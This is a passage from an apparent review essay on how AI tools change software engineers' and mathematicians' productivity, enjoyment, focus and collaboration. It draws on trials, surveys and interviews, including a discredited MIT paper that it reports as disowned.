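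*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Developers also spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

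Even so, the developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, and many kept using it after the trial. They may have misjudged their speed because time spent reading and prompting can pass more easily than time spent stuck on a problem. But some also liked working this way. When METR later invited them to a second trial, in which they would again do some tasks without AI, one was torn about joining because "I really like using AI!" An employer who measured only speed would have concluded in early 2025 that these developers were better off without AI, though at least some of them would have disagreed.

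The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers about 18% less time and the new ones about 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no change. The real gains were probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR concluded in a progress report that recent models speed developers up materially.

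The problems with this trial are better evidence about enjoyment than its estimates are. METR paid developers $50 an hour for work they chose themselves, but a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of it without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay explains some of the reluctance, since the first trial paid $150 an hour.

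One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This sounds like the contrast effect from the short experiments, except that here it had lasted for months. The refusals show that developers strongly prefer working with AI to working without it, but they could have this preference either because AI had made the work more pleasant or because it had made working without AI feel worse. The preference is also weak evidence of whether they liked their jobs more than they had before AI existed.

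#### Mental effort and fulfilment at SAP

In a field study of how demanding such work feels, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues followed 22 developers at the Californian offices of SAP, a German software company, for several days. On the first and last days, the developers worked on set tasks, mostly with Copilot. In between, they did their normal jobs and recorded each task, how mentally demanding and productive it felt, and whether they had used AI.

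On the set tasks, Copilot made the work feel less mentally demanding, as long as people used only its code suggestions or only its chat window. But in their normal jobs, developers found development work more mentally demanding with AI, rating the load at 4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.14 without it. They also didn't feel significantly more productive with AI.

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025), the first report on the study, also found a heavier load with AI, but higher perceived productivity. That comparison covered all the tasks that participants recorded, including meetings and breaks, where they rarely used AI, so it is fairer to compare only development work done with and without AI.

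Two explanations could account for the heavier load. The set tasks mostly came from a standard collection of small programming problems, where a developer can see fairly quickly whether the answer is right. Real code has to fit into a large system, so checking it takes more thought. Alternatively, developers may have turned to AI for their hardest tasks, in which case AI would not have caused the difficulty. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues didn't randomly assign AI to the everyday tasks, so the data can't show which explanation is right. They had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour a day, so the days weren't entirely normal.

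Before any of this, the developers filled in a questionnaire about AI at work. Everyone agreed that AI was helpful for monotonous tasks, and most thought it made their work less strenuous. But ten of the 22 disagreed with the statement "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work", more than disagreed with any other statement. The average answer was 2.91 out of 5, but the developers were split. If ten people answered 1 or 2, the other twelve must have averaged at least 3.7, so a fair number did find that AI made their work more fulfilling.

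Someone whose fulfilment hadn't changed should also disagree with the statement, so disagreeing doesn't mean feeling less fulfilled. The result fits the distinction between a pleasant task and a meaningful one, because AI could remove a lot of tedium without giving anyone a stronger sense of purpose. The result comes from 22 volunteers at one firm who answered once, so it can't show whether their fulfilment had changed or how common either opinion is elsewhere.

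### Doing more because AI makes it possible

Some developers in METR's second trial said they worked on something unrelated while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long either task had taken. These developers used the waiting time for more work, whereas it had been idle time for developers in the first trial.

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, saw the same thing across a whole company. From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology firm with about 200 employees. They observed staff two days a week, followed the internal messaging channels, and held more than 40 long interviews with engineers, designers, product managers, researchers and operations staff. The firm offered subscriptions to AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

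People worked faster and took on a wider range of tasks. Product managers and designers started writing code, and researchers did engineering work. Employees also attempted things they would previously have postponed, avoided or paid somebody else to do. Many described this as just trying things out, and they felt less dependent on colleagues. A product manager who builds a working prototype for the first time gets more skill variety and probably more task identity.

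Colleagues' use of AI created checking work for the engineers. They reviewed and corrected code that colleagues had produced with AI, finished changes those colleagues had left half done, and coached people who were "vibe-coding", or programming by telling an AI what they wanted. Much of this happened in chat threads or quick conversations at somebody's desk, outside the formal review process, so a manager could easily overlook it.

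By contrast, Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free Copilot reviewed less of other people's code. The results may differ because of who had the AI. The Copilot study compared similar maintainers with and without free access, all of them skilled programmers. At the technology company, people who couldn't judge code were also producing it, so someone else had to check it. If that is right, studies that give AI to one person at a time won't measure much of the checking work it creates for others.

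Work also spread into breaks. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and while files loaded, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working. Some noticed only later that their breaks no longer left them rested.

Finally, people kept more tasks going at once. An engineer might write code by hand while AI wrote another version, run several agents in parallel, or revive an old project because an agent could handle it in the background. Having a "partner" gave people a sense of momentum, but they constantly switched attention and checked outputs, which leaves little room for flow.

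#### Why the extra work feels good at first

Employees at the company took on the work without being ordered to, but it didn't leave all of them feeling better off. In an interview with Laura Counts, of Berkeley's business school, Ye said the biggest surprise was a contrast in how people talked. They spoke of momentum and of being able to do more when they described prompting and experimenting, but some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they reflected on their work as a whole.

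The hypothetical engineer can show how both might be true. Suppose she works 40 hours a week and rates them 6 on average, for a total of 240. She then starts a side project with AI, which takes two hours a week out of her breaks. At first she rates those hours 8, which adds 16 to the total. But having one more thing to keep track of lowers the rating of each of her other 40 hours by 0.2, which subtracts 8. Her total has risen by 8, and she probably feels that it has risen more, because two exciting hours are easier to notice than 40 hours that are each slightly worse.

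After a few months the novelty has worn off, and she rates the project 3. It now adds 6 and still takes away 8. She has also lost two hours of rest, which the total doesn't include. It would be sensible to drop the project, but her colleagues may be relying on it by now.

Ranganathan and Ye describe this last step as a cycle. AI made people faster, and because they could see how much their colleagues were getting done, they came to expect that speed from each other without anyone demanding it. To meet those expectations, they used more AI, which let them attempt still more. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more."

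Employees can therefore enjoy each extra task while their job satisfaction falls. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recognised the pattern and called the productivity boost from language models "exhausting".

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies agree on when to use AI and when to stop. They suggest protecting periods of uninterrupted work, delaying non-urgent updates and making time for conversation with colleagues. These ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test them, and following them would mean resisting what made the extra work attractive.

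#### One company without a comparison group

The eight months of observation give the most detailed picture of where freed time goes, but they can't show that AI caused all of the changes, because there was no similar company without AI to compare with. Employees might have become busier because the business was growing or a competitor was catching up, and in either case they would have used AI to keep up. AI agents also improved a great deal during 2025, so the people Ranganathan and Ye interviewed in December were using different tools from the people they met in April.

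A technology firm with 200 employees may also attract people who like taking on extra work, and they will respond to AI differently from people who would rather leave at five. The article reports research in progress and gives no figures for hours worked, so it doesn't show how much longer the days became. It warns that such habits could lead to burnout but doesn't report how many people burned out. Finding out whether AI users elsewhere work longer requires data from many employers, such as national time diaries.

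In a six-month experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms, researchers randomly chose who got an AI tool built into the software that workers already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the experiment, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

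Part of the difference probably comes from the tools. An assistant that drafts emails helps people get through messages they would have answered anyway, while a coding agent lets a designer attempt something entirely new. The rest may come from who had access to AI. The experiment gave it to individuals, and someone who gets through their email faster than their colleagues can go home earlier because expectations are still based on the old speed. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, everyone had access, so expectations could rise for everybody.

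## What software engineers report about their own work

At the company Ranganathan and Ye observed, people enjoyed the extra work AI made possible, but some felt stretched when they looked back. Engineers give similarly mixed accounts of their own jobs in surveys and interviews. Most say AI makes them more productive, and many are glad to lose the tasks they dislike. Some also say they have lost deep focus, control over their code or everyday contact with colleagues, and they disagree about whether the gains are worth it.

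### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. On average, the staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%.

Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* estimated that 44% of their work with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. One engineer said that the more exciting a task was, "the more likely I am to not use Claude". But the survey question contrasted unenjoyable work with work they would have enjoyed, so their estimate implies that they would have enjoyed doing the other 56%.

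The 44% is hard to interpret because the survey didn't measure how much of their work people enjoyed in general. An engineer who disliked 44% of her work overall was giving Claude a typical mixture, but one who disliked only 30% was more likely to hand over a dull task than a pleasant one. The average is also rough because the survey offered answers only in bands of 20 percentage points.

Boredom was only one reason engineers used Claude. They also gave it tasks that were easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, unimportant or outside their expertise. Such tasks can still be fun, which may be why so much of the work they handed over was enjoyable.

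#### Work that nobody would have done

The staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it, including interactive dashboards, exploratory experiments, and useful but tedious documentation and tests. If they used Claude for 59% of a 40-hour week, that is about 24 hours, and 27% of that is more than six. This crude estimate suggests that a good part of the time Claude saved went to additional work, though Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell from their data where the saved time went.

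This additional work also changes what the 44% means, because Claude doesn't spare engineers a boring task if they would never have done it. Suppose an engineer does 100 equally large tasks with Claude. By these averages, she would not have enjoyed 44 of them, and 27 would not have happened otherwise. Claude therefore spared her anywhere from 17 dull tasks, if all 27 were among the 44, to 44, if none were. The tedious documentation suggests some overlap, but other new work sounds enjoyable. One researcher called running many copies of Claude on different approaches to the same problem "exciting and more creative".

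Some of the new work also makes the rest of the job more pleasant. In the transcripts, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed what the staff call "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly structured code or a missing shortcut, which people would normally put off. If the hypothetical engineer spends an hour having Claude repair a clumsy tool, and this raises her rating of each of her other 39 hours by 0.1, she gains 3.9 points that week and continues to benefit in later weeks. The 8.6% is a share of tasks, not time, but the benefit of a repair depends little on how long it took.

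By the spring of 2026, Claude was doing such work on a much larger scale. That April, it shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

#### Moving into the enjoyable tasks

Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. The programmers in Sergeyuk and colleagues' survey enjoyed building new features more than any other activity and were least willing to delegate it. The transcript figures are shares of all use, so they don't show how much more of this work Claude did in total, but they do show that engineers used it for more than drudgery.

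Most of the people Anthropic interviewed still did high-level design themselves. But they said the boundary between their work and the models' was a "moving target" that they adjusted as the models improved. One estimated that more than 70% of their work was now reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

Anthropic received 68 survey responses from posts in internal messaging channels and 64 by contacting 207 people directly, and it interviewed the first 53 who replied. This was not a random sample, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The survey also began by asking for the respondent's name, so employees were giving their opinions of Claude, under their own names, to their employer, which sells it. Their praise therefore deserves somewhat less weight than their complaints.

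The question behind the 44% was the survey's only one on enjoyment or job satisfaction. The rest of the evidence on how people felt comes from the interviews, which Anthropic reports mostly as quotations rather than counts. At the time, staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI, but the poll didn't update the figures on enjoyment.

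### More productive but less absorbed

Engineers elsewhere also report moving from creating to checking. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 respondents, and 95 of them also answered the second. They came from 28 countries, though 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand.

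In both rounds, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. By the second, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and refactoring as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. They found that the balance had moved towards verification over the six months.

On average, engineers still thought that AI saved them a little time on verification. On a scale where 3 meant "about the same" time as without AI, the average for verification rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Only reviewing code ended up above 3, at 3.16. These averages may miss a lot of checking, because someone who reads a suggestion and rejects it may not think of that as reviewing or testing. Vella and Blincoe propose a separate category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

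They also asked whether AI had made three things better or worse: how quickly engineers got useful feedback, how much mental effort the work took, and how well they could stay in flow. The share who said at least one had become worse rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 to about 25 of the 94 people with complete answers. Flow was the most common complaint, and the number who said AI had damaged it rose from about seven to about 19.

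The average ratings for flow and mental effort fell only slightly, from 3.54 to 3.36 and from 3.74 to 3.60, and both declines could be due to chance. The average rating for feedback rose significantly. A rating above 3 means that AI had improved matters, so the average engineer still thought that AI helped with all three, while a growing minority thought that it harmed at least one. Opinions about flow also spread out, with 27% giving a higher rating than before and 35% a lower one.

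Several things could explain why people became less satisfied in six months. The novelty may have worn off, or they may have started using AI for harder tasks. Their tools also changed, with 82% of those who answered both rounds using a different combination by the second. The survey may understate the dissatisfaction, because it excluded people who had given up on AI, and disillusioned users had less reason to fill in a second questionnaire.

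Engineers whose experience got worse didn't tend to feel less productive, so a manager who asked only about output would have missed the decline. One engineer wrote that using AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process".

#### Tired but more interested

*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent and infrequent users of AI among 415 software practitioners recruited by email from open-source communities. Frequent users were more likely to say their workload was manageable (69% against 55%) and less likely to say they were losing interest in work (46% against 60%). But nearly two thirds of each group felt mentally and physically exhausted.

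The title refers to speed that hides extra effort elsewhere. Most of the frequent users said they changed more lines of code per day, but 84% said AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. A quarter of them did more reviews than before, compared with a tenth of infrequent users. Some of the extra work to review came from colleagues. One respondent resented spending more time on a colleague's document than the colleague seemed to have spent writing it. Another did not want to hand the coding to AI "only to become a professional code reviewer".

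Frequent users, though, were less likely to report losing interest in their work. AI may have removed enough tedium to keep them interested, but people who were already interested may also have been more eager to try new tools. The high figure for infrequent users, many of whom hardly used AI, suggests that much of the loss of interest had causes other than AI. Afroz and colleagues can't separate these explanations with a single survey, and their question was about work in general, not AI.

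DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams each year and relates their use of AI to various outcomes. In 2025 these included time spent on valuable work, code quality and team performance, according to a talk published by IT Revolution. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the changes linked to using more AI were "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement". One explanation in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is that AI does some of the grunt work, such as writing boilerplate, and leaves developers more time to deploy code.

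This is a modest version of what AI companies promise, but DORA offers it as a hypothesis. Releases also became less stable as AI use rose, which probably means more repair work. A developer may also find work valuable without enjoying it, as many do with security reviews.

### Programming with and without AI

Mali and colleagues had 48 people rate the same 26 statements about programming twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it, whereas the surveys above asked people whether AI had changed their work. The participants were 33 software engineers, nine students and six researchers or educators. They answered between June and September 2026, so they had used much better tools than the engineers in the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

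The table gives average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I enter a deep focus state | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I have control over the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
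| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| I repeat the same type of task many times | 3.15 | 3.23 |

The first five differences are statistically significant. In the job characteristics model, less control over design is a loss of autonomy. Losing track of the code probably makes it harder to feel responsible for the result. Mali and colleagues suggest that engineers lose focus because they turn to something else while an AI tool works on a request, which can take from seconds to hours.

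The answers about repetition are the most relevant to drudgery. If AI were taking over repetitive tasks, engineers should say they repeat themselves less when they use it, but they reported almost no change. Mali and colleagues tested for a difference of half a point or more in either direction and concluded that the true difference was probably smaller. Perhaps engineers now repeat similar prompts instead of similar code. Mali and colleagues also point out that people have less reason to make code reusable when AI can write new code so easily.

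Other answers are hard to take literally. People agreed about equally that they wrote large blocks of original code from scratch when they worked with AI and when they worked without it, although most of Vella and Blincoe's engineers said that AI had cut the time they spent writing code. Some respondents may have counted code that AI wrote for them. The questionnaire also didn't define "programming with AI", so some people may have been thinking of autocomplete and others of a team of agents.

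The sample is also small and self-selected. Mali and colleagues recruited through one American university's mailing list, developer blogs, and programming groups on Reddit, Discord and Slack, where people tend to have stronger opinions about AI than the average programmer. Respondents rated programming with AI first, and many had to remember what programming without it was like. People who enjoyed that time may remember it as better than it was. The largest differences are probably real, though their exact size is much less certain. For example, 26 people reported less deep focus with AI and only four reported more.

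### Fewer questions to colleagues

An engineer who asks AI for help has less reason to ask a colleague. One of the people Anthropic interviewed in 2025 sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. About half of the interviewees said they worked with colleagues as much as before, but others noticed less contact. Some were relieved not to take up other people's time. Others missed the contact, including one who found it sad to "need" colleagues less.

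This change can help some engineers while making other engineers' work less rewarding. One senior engineer said that juniors came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. The senior engineer lost a rewarding part of the job. Surveying only the juniors or only the seniors on such a team would be misleading.

In Anthropic's June 2026 report, an employee described work before AI as a "gift economy of small favors". Favours such as help with a script would not have appeared in a job description, but the employee said that asking for one created a little debt and a little awareness of each other. Claude was faster and created no debt, but the employee saw each request to it as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

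*Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an interview with Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code. She said her team began to find the work lonely "because we all started just working with our agents so much". The team introduced hackathons, and lunches where people program in pairs and watch how others use Claude. Fung considered both successful but gave no figures.

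In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung explains that engineers on her team used to take questions about a piece of code to the person who wrote it. Now that Claude helps with every change, knowing who made it is no longer enough, so the team's norm is to ask Claude first and then consider whether to automate the question. An engineer on such a team might prefer to ask a person and still find that nobody knows the answer. One of Vella and Blincoe's respondents made a similar point about colleagues who use AI heavily, saying they trusted them "much less to know what exactly their code is doing".

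Pair programming at lunch replaces some of this contact, but somebody has to schedule it. People bring a question to a colleague's desk because they need that person's help, and this need is part of what the employee who described the gift economy missed. Nobody has tested whether scheduled contact makes up for the loss.

Engineers who ask their colleagues fewer questions don't necessarily have fewer meetings. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, more than 90% of people reported no change in how many meetings they attended or how long they spent in them. Some engineers may therefore have lost informal conversations while keeping the scheduled meetings, which few people particularly like. A company that tracked only calendars and email would probably conclude that AI had not changed collaboration.

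In *At What Cost?*, Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) worry most about junior developers, who learn by asking questions and reviewing code with experienced colleagues. They write that AI could make the work "faster, but lonelier". This is a position paper without new data. A senior engineer at Anthropic thought juniors were learning faster. Both could be right if juniors get better answers from AI but learn less about how experienced engineers think.

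AI work can also be lonely when it involves little engineering. Rogelberg reports that members of Meta's 6,500-person applied AI team complained that their work improving the company's models was menial and gave them little contact with other employees. This resembles what Bankins and Formosa call minding the machine. Meta had also cut 8,000 jobs that year and, by its chief technology officer's account, reorganised its AI division badly, so the tasks were probably not the only cause of low morale.

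### Why the same change pleases one engineer and saddens another

Anthropic's interviewees disagreed most about the loss of hands-on coding. One had expected to feel scared or bored by now but felt excited instead. They had realised that their pleasure came from what the code achieved, not from writing it. Another, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era" because feeling competent at programming was a core part of their satisfaction. A third missed the flow of refactoring but would "gladly give that up" to get more done.

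Anthropic suggests that people's reactions depend on which parts of software engineering they find most meaningful. Under the fulfilment formula, the same change could lower one engineer's average rating and raise another's. In the earlier example, AI took over 12 hours of the hypothetical engineer's building, and she spent eight of them on checking and four on design. Her average rating fell from 5.75 to 5.25. A colleague with the same week who cares mainly about results might rate building and checking 5 each, and dull tasks and design the same as she does. The colleague's average would rise from 4.85 to 5.15. This fits what Kumar and colleagues found at Microsoft, where satisfied developers' actual weeks were closer to their ideal weeks than those of dissatisfied developers.

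But "craft" covers several things that engineers can lose. Someone who misses the experience of refactoring could get it back by writing code by hand at the weekend. The engineer with 25 years' experience may have lost something a hobby can't replace, because part of the satisfaction came from having a skill the job required.

People can also lose the advantage of being better at something than others. Willison, a programmer, says in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* that building working prototypes very quickly used to be a "superpower", but now "anyone can do what I could do". Willison can still build prototypes, and faster than before. Gans's model of replaceable workers describes this loss of advantage.

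One employee quoted in Anthropic's 2026 report seemed to feel unnecessary on some days and lost on others. When everything worked, the employee couldn't help thinking that "nothing I do matters". When everything broke, the employee had "no idea what I've been up to anymore". The bad days seem similar to the situation of Bainbridge's plant operator, who must step in after losing touch with the process. More reliable AI would lead to fewer of these days and more days when the employee feels unnecessary. One quotation can't show how common either feeling is.

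#### Whether experience explains the difference

Explaining engineers' reactions to AI by their values is circular if the only evidence that someone values results is that they like working with AI. A proper test needs a separate measure, and the best candidate in these surveys is experience. People who started programming before AI chose a job that consisted largely of writing code, and those who disliked it have had time to leave. Those who remain have spent years building the skill. If attachment to the craft explains who is unhappy, experienced engineers should report larger losses, especially of focus and control.

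Mali and colleagues found larger differences among experienced programmers. Across all 26 statements, scored so that higher was meant to be better, the 34 people with at least five years' experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower than programming without it. The gap was 0.10 for the 14 people with less experience. It tended to widen with experience, reaching 0.92 among the eight people with more than 15 years.

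However, the pattern was too broad to attribute to the craft in particular. The experienced group had the more negative difference on 23 of the 26 statements, but the gap between the groups was not significant on any single statement. If the experienced group had cared about focus and control but not about looking things up, the groups should have differed mainly on focus and control. A general preference for the way one learned to work, or a rosy memory of it, would produce differences on nearly every statement.

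The experienced group rated programming without AI 0.28 points higher than the inexperienced group did, which accounts for about half of the gap between the groups. They may have enjoyed it more because they were better at it, or they may have been nostalgic. The inexperienced group also had little basis for comparison, because 12 of its 14 members had programmed without AI for no more than two years, and eight of them were students.

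Another problem is that the scoring treats searching documentation and stepping through code with a debugger as good things, so someone who was delighted to stop doing both would look worse off. The 0.64 is therefore better evidence that AI changed experienced programmers' work than that it made them unhappier.

Expectations can also shape the answers. Mali and colleagues separately analysed nine people who had never programmed with AI. They rated programming without AI the same as everyone else did but rated programming with AI much lower, at 2.50 against 3.27 for people who had tried it. They expected to do far less bug fixing and refactoring with AI, while people who used it reported almost no change in either. Avoiding AI may have left them with an inaccurate picture of it, or they may have avoided it because they correctly guessed that they wouldn't like it.

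Experience can also make working with AI more rewarding. One senior engineer at Anthropic was less worried about losing skills than a junior should be, because years of doing things "the hard way" had taught them what a right answer looks like. Checking AI's work is probably less tedious for someone who can spot mistakes quickly. The developers in METR's trials were experienced, and many refused to go back to working without AI.

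Willison and the Anthropic engineer who mourned the end of an era both have 25 years' experience, so experience alone can't explain their different reactions to AI. AI seems to have made the Anthropic engineer's old skills less necessary, but Willison says that using coding agents well takes "every inch" of that experience. Running four agents at once leaves Willison "wiped out for the day" by about 11 in the morning.

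The other surveys don't answer this question either. When analyzing written answers, Vella and Blincoe judged their sample too small to compare subgroups. Anthropic asked respondents about their years of experience but published no comparison of enjoyment by experience. The idea that attachment to the craft makes the change more painful is plausible and fits the interviews, but the only numbers supporting it come from 48 people.

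The engineers may also be reacting to different changes. One may spend the freed time building dashboards she always wanted, while another spends it reviewing code that colleagues generated and barely read. The first will sound as though she cares about results and the second as though she misses the craft, even if their tastes are the same. To separate tastes from circumstances, researchers would have to ask engineers what they enjoy before their teams adopt AI, then record how they spend their time afterwards. Vella and Blincoe started with people who already used AI, and Mali and colleagues relied on memory for the comparison.

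## What scientists and mathematicians report

Engineers who hand their coding to AI can often keep the design, which many of them enjoy more. Researchers may have more to lose, because AI now comes up with ideas too, and the ideas are probably what drew many of them to research. The most quoted figure on how this feels is worthless as evidence, because it comes from a paper that MIT has disowned. That paper reported that 82% of materials scientists became less satisfied with their work after AI took over generating ideas. Mathematicians are a better source, because in 2026 they watched AI solve hundreds of open problems in their field.

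### Where the 82% came from

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have studied more than 1,000 researchers at an American company that had introduced an AI tool for suggesting new materials. The tool supposedly led to 44% more new materials and 39% more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The top tenth of scientists supposedly became 81% more productive, according to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

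The drop in satisfaction was easy to believe because it fit the theory so well. The hypothetical engineer's job got worse when AI took over building things and left her with more checking. Similarly, the scientists seemed to have lost the most creative part of their work and been left judging AI's suggestions, so they produced more but enjoyed it less.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Two economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote had taken their doubts to the university. They were Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who co-wrote *Expertise*, the study of accounting and inventory clerks. Both said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

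MIT asked arXiv, which hosted the paper, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it, to withdraw it. arXiv removed it, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to an editor's note on *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an Atlantic podcast episode about the paper. Toner-Rodgers had left MIT by then and did not reply to The Atlantic's request for comment.

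MIT did not explain what was wrong with the data because student privacy law prevented it from publishing the outcome of its review. People outside MIT therefore can't tell whether any part of the paper describes real scientists. Neither the 82% figure nor MIT's rejection of the paper is evidence about how AI affects scientists' happiness.

That may be hard, because many people repeated the paper's claims. The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Nature's news section covered it too, and Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* mentions the supposed drop in workers' happiness as part of the story that spread. A reader who saw the finding in a newspaper and again in a central bank's report could easily have counted it as two pieces of evidence.

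### What early-career mathematicians enjoy and what they fear

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students in mathematics at MIT, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in October 2026. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, they had planned a small questionnaire for their own department so they could write the department a letter about the trouble AI was causing. The questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered it, most of them in the United States.

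In the best-known result, about 70% of respondents thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. That result is mainly about careers, but other questions come closer to measuring enjoyment. The table compares the two kinds, using figures from Romero (2026), *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*.

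| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% | 9% |
| Chance of a job that can lead to tenure | 76% | 7% |
| Motivation to do mathematical research | 77% | 10% |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The last row comes closest to measuring task enjoyment. It covers only people who had used AI in their research, more than half of whom disliked it. Yet DeepTech reports that over 60% of these users paid for AI themselves, and that about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Unlike the programmers who refused to work without AI in METR's second trial, many of these mathematicians keep using it although they would apparently rather not, so using AI, or even paying for it, is poor evidence of enjoying it.

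The loss of motivation is harder to interpret. Among respondents who described how they used AI, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove specific results. Only 13% had used it to generate a complete proof, so most of the people who lost motivation had probably never done so. Their tasks had changed less than their idea of what AI could do. This fits Gans's model, in which a capable machine makes a task less meaningful even if nobody uses it.

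But a doctoral student who expects never to get a permanent job also has less reason to spend three years on a hard problem, even if she loves it as much as ever. The question about motivation can't distinguish her from somebody who has stopped caring about the solution. Asking tenured professors the same question would help, because they face the same AI without the same fear for their jobs.

Another survey question has the same difficulty. About three quarters of those who answered said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had been working on. Romero reports that 86 people would be "very unhappy" and six "very happy". If mathematicians mainly wanted to know whether a statement is true, more of them should have been pleased, so much of the reward must come from finding the answer themselves. But the problem may also be a student's thesis topic, and the student could lose a year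 or more of work as well as the pleasure of solving it.

Some respondents had become more secretive about unfinished work in case a colleague gave the problem to an AI model. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still investigating and came back with an AI-generated proof. If such secrecy became common, even mathematicians who never used AI could lose much of the conversation that makes research sociable. The engineers who asked Claude instead of a colleague also lost conversation, but they got an answer in exchange.

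The survey probably overstates how unhappy young mathematicians are on the whole. Brandenberger and colleagues stress that participation was voluntary and that the sample doesn't represent the profession. The questionnaire also began as a way to collect complaints, so it likely attracted people who had some. The timing could distort the answers in either direction. Most people answered in the middle of a shock, which may wear off, but almost all answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6 and before Anthropic's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November.

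#### Which tasks they hand over

The mathematicians' list of uses also gives a rough picture of what researchers delegate, with searching the literature and looking for mistakes first and whole proofs last. In 2025, Anthropic's own engineers and researchers similarly tended to hand over work that was easy to check and keep the high-level design for themselves.

The order isn't a list of preferences, though. Few people had AI write complete proofs partly because the models available to them rarely managed it until the summer of 2026. The survey therefore doesn't distinguish mathematicians who would gladly hand off a tedious proof from those who would never give up a beautiful one, since neither group has delegated a whole proof. As the models improve, those who want to delegate proofs will start to, and the others may have to.

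Laboratory scientists could divide work with AI quite differently from mathematicians. AI can finish a proof without any physical work, but a chemist still has to make the compound and test whether it behaves as the model predicted. If AI suggests candidates faster than the laboratory can test them, testing takes up more of the week. Some scientists like bench work and would welcome that, while others put up with it for the sake of the ideas. Toner-Rodgers's paper seemed to show which group was larger, but it has been withdrawn, so the question remains open.

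### A proof whose main ideas came from AI

Suppose a company wants to connect ten offices by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists have had fast ways to find one for decades, but they didn't know whether a method that makes no random choices could always find one in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network.

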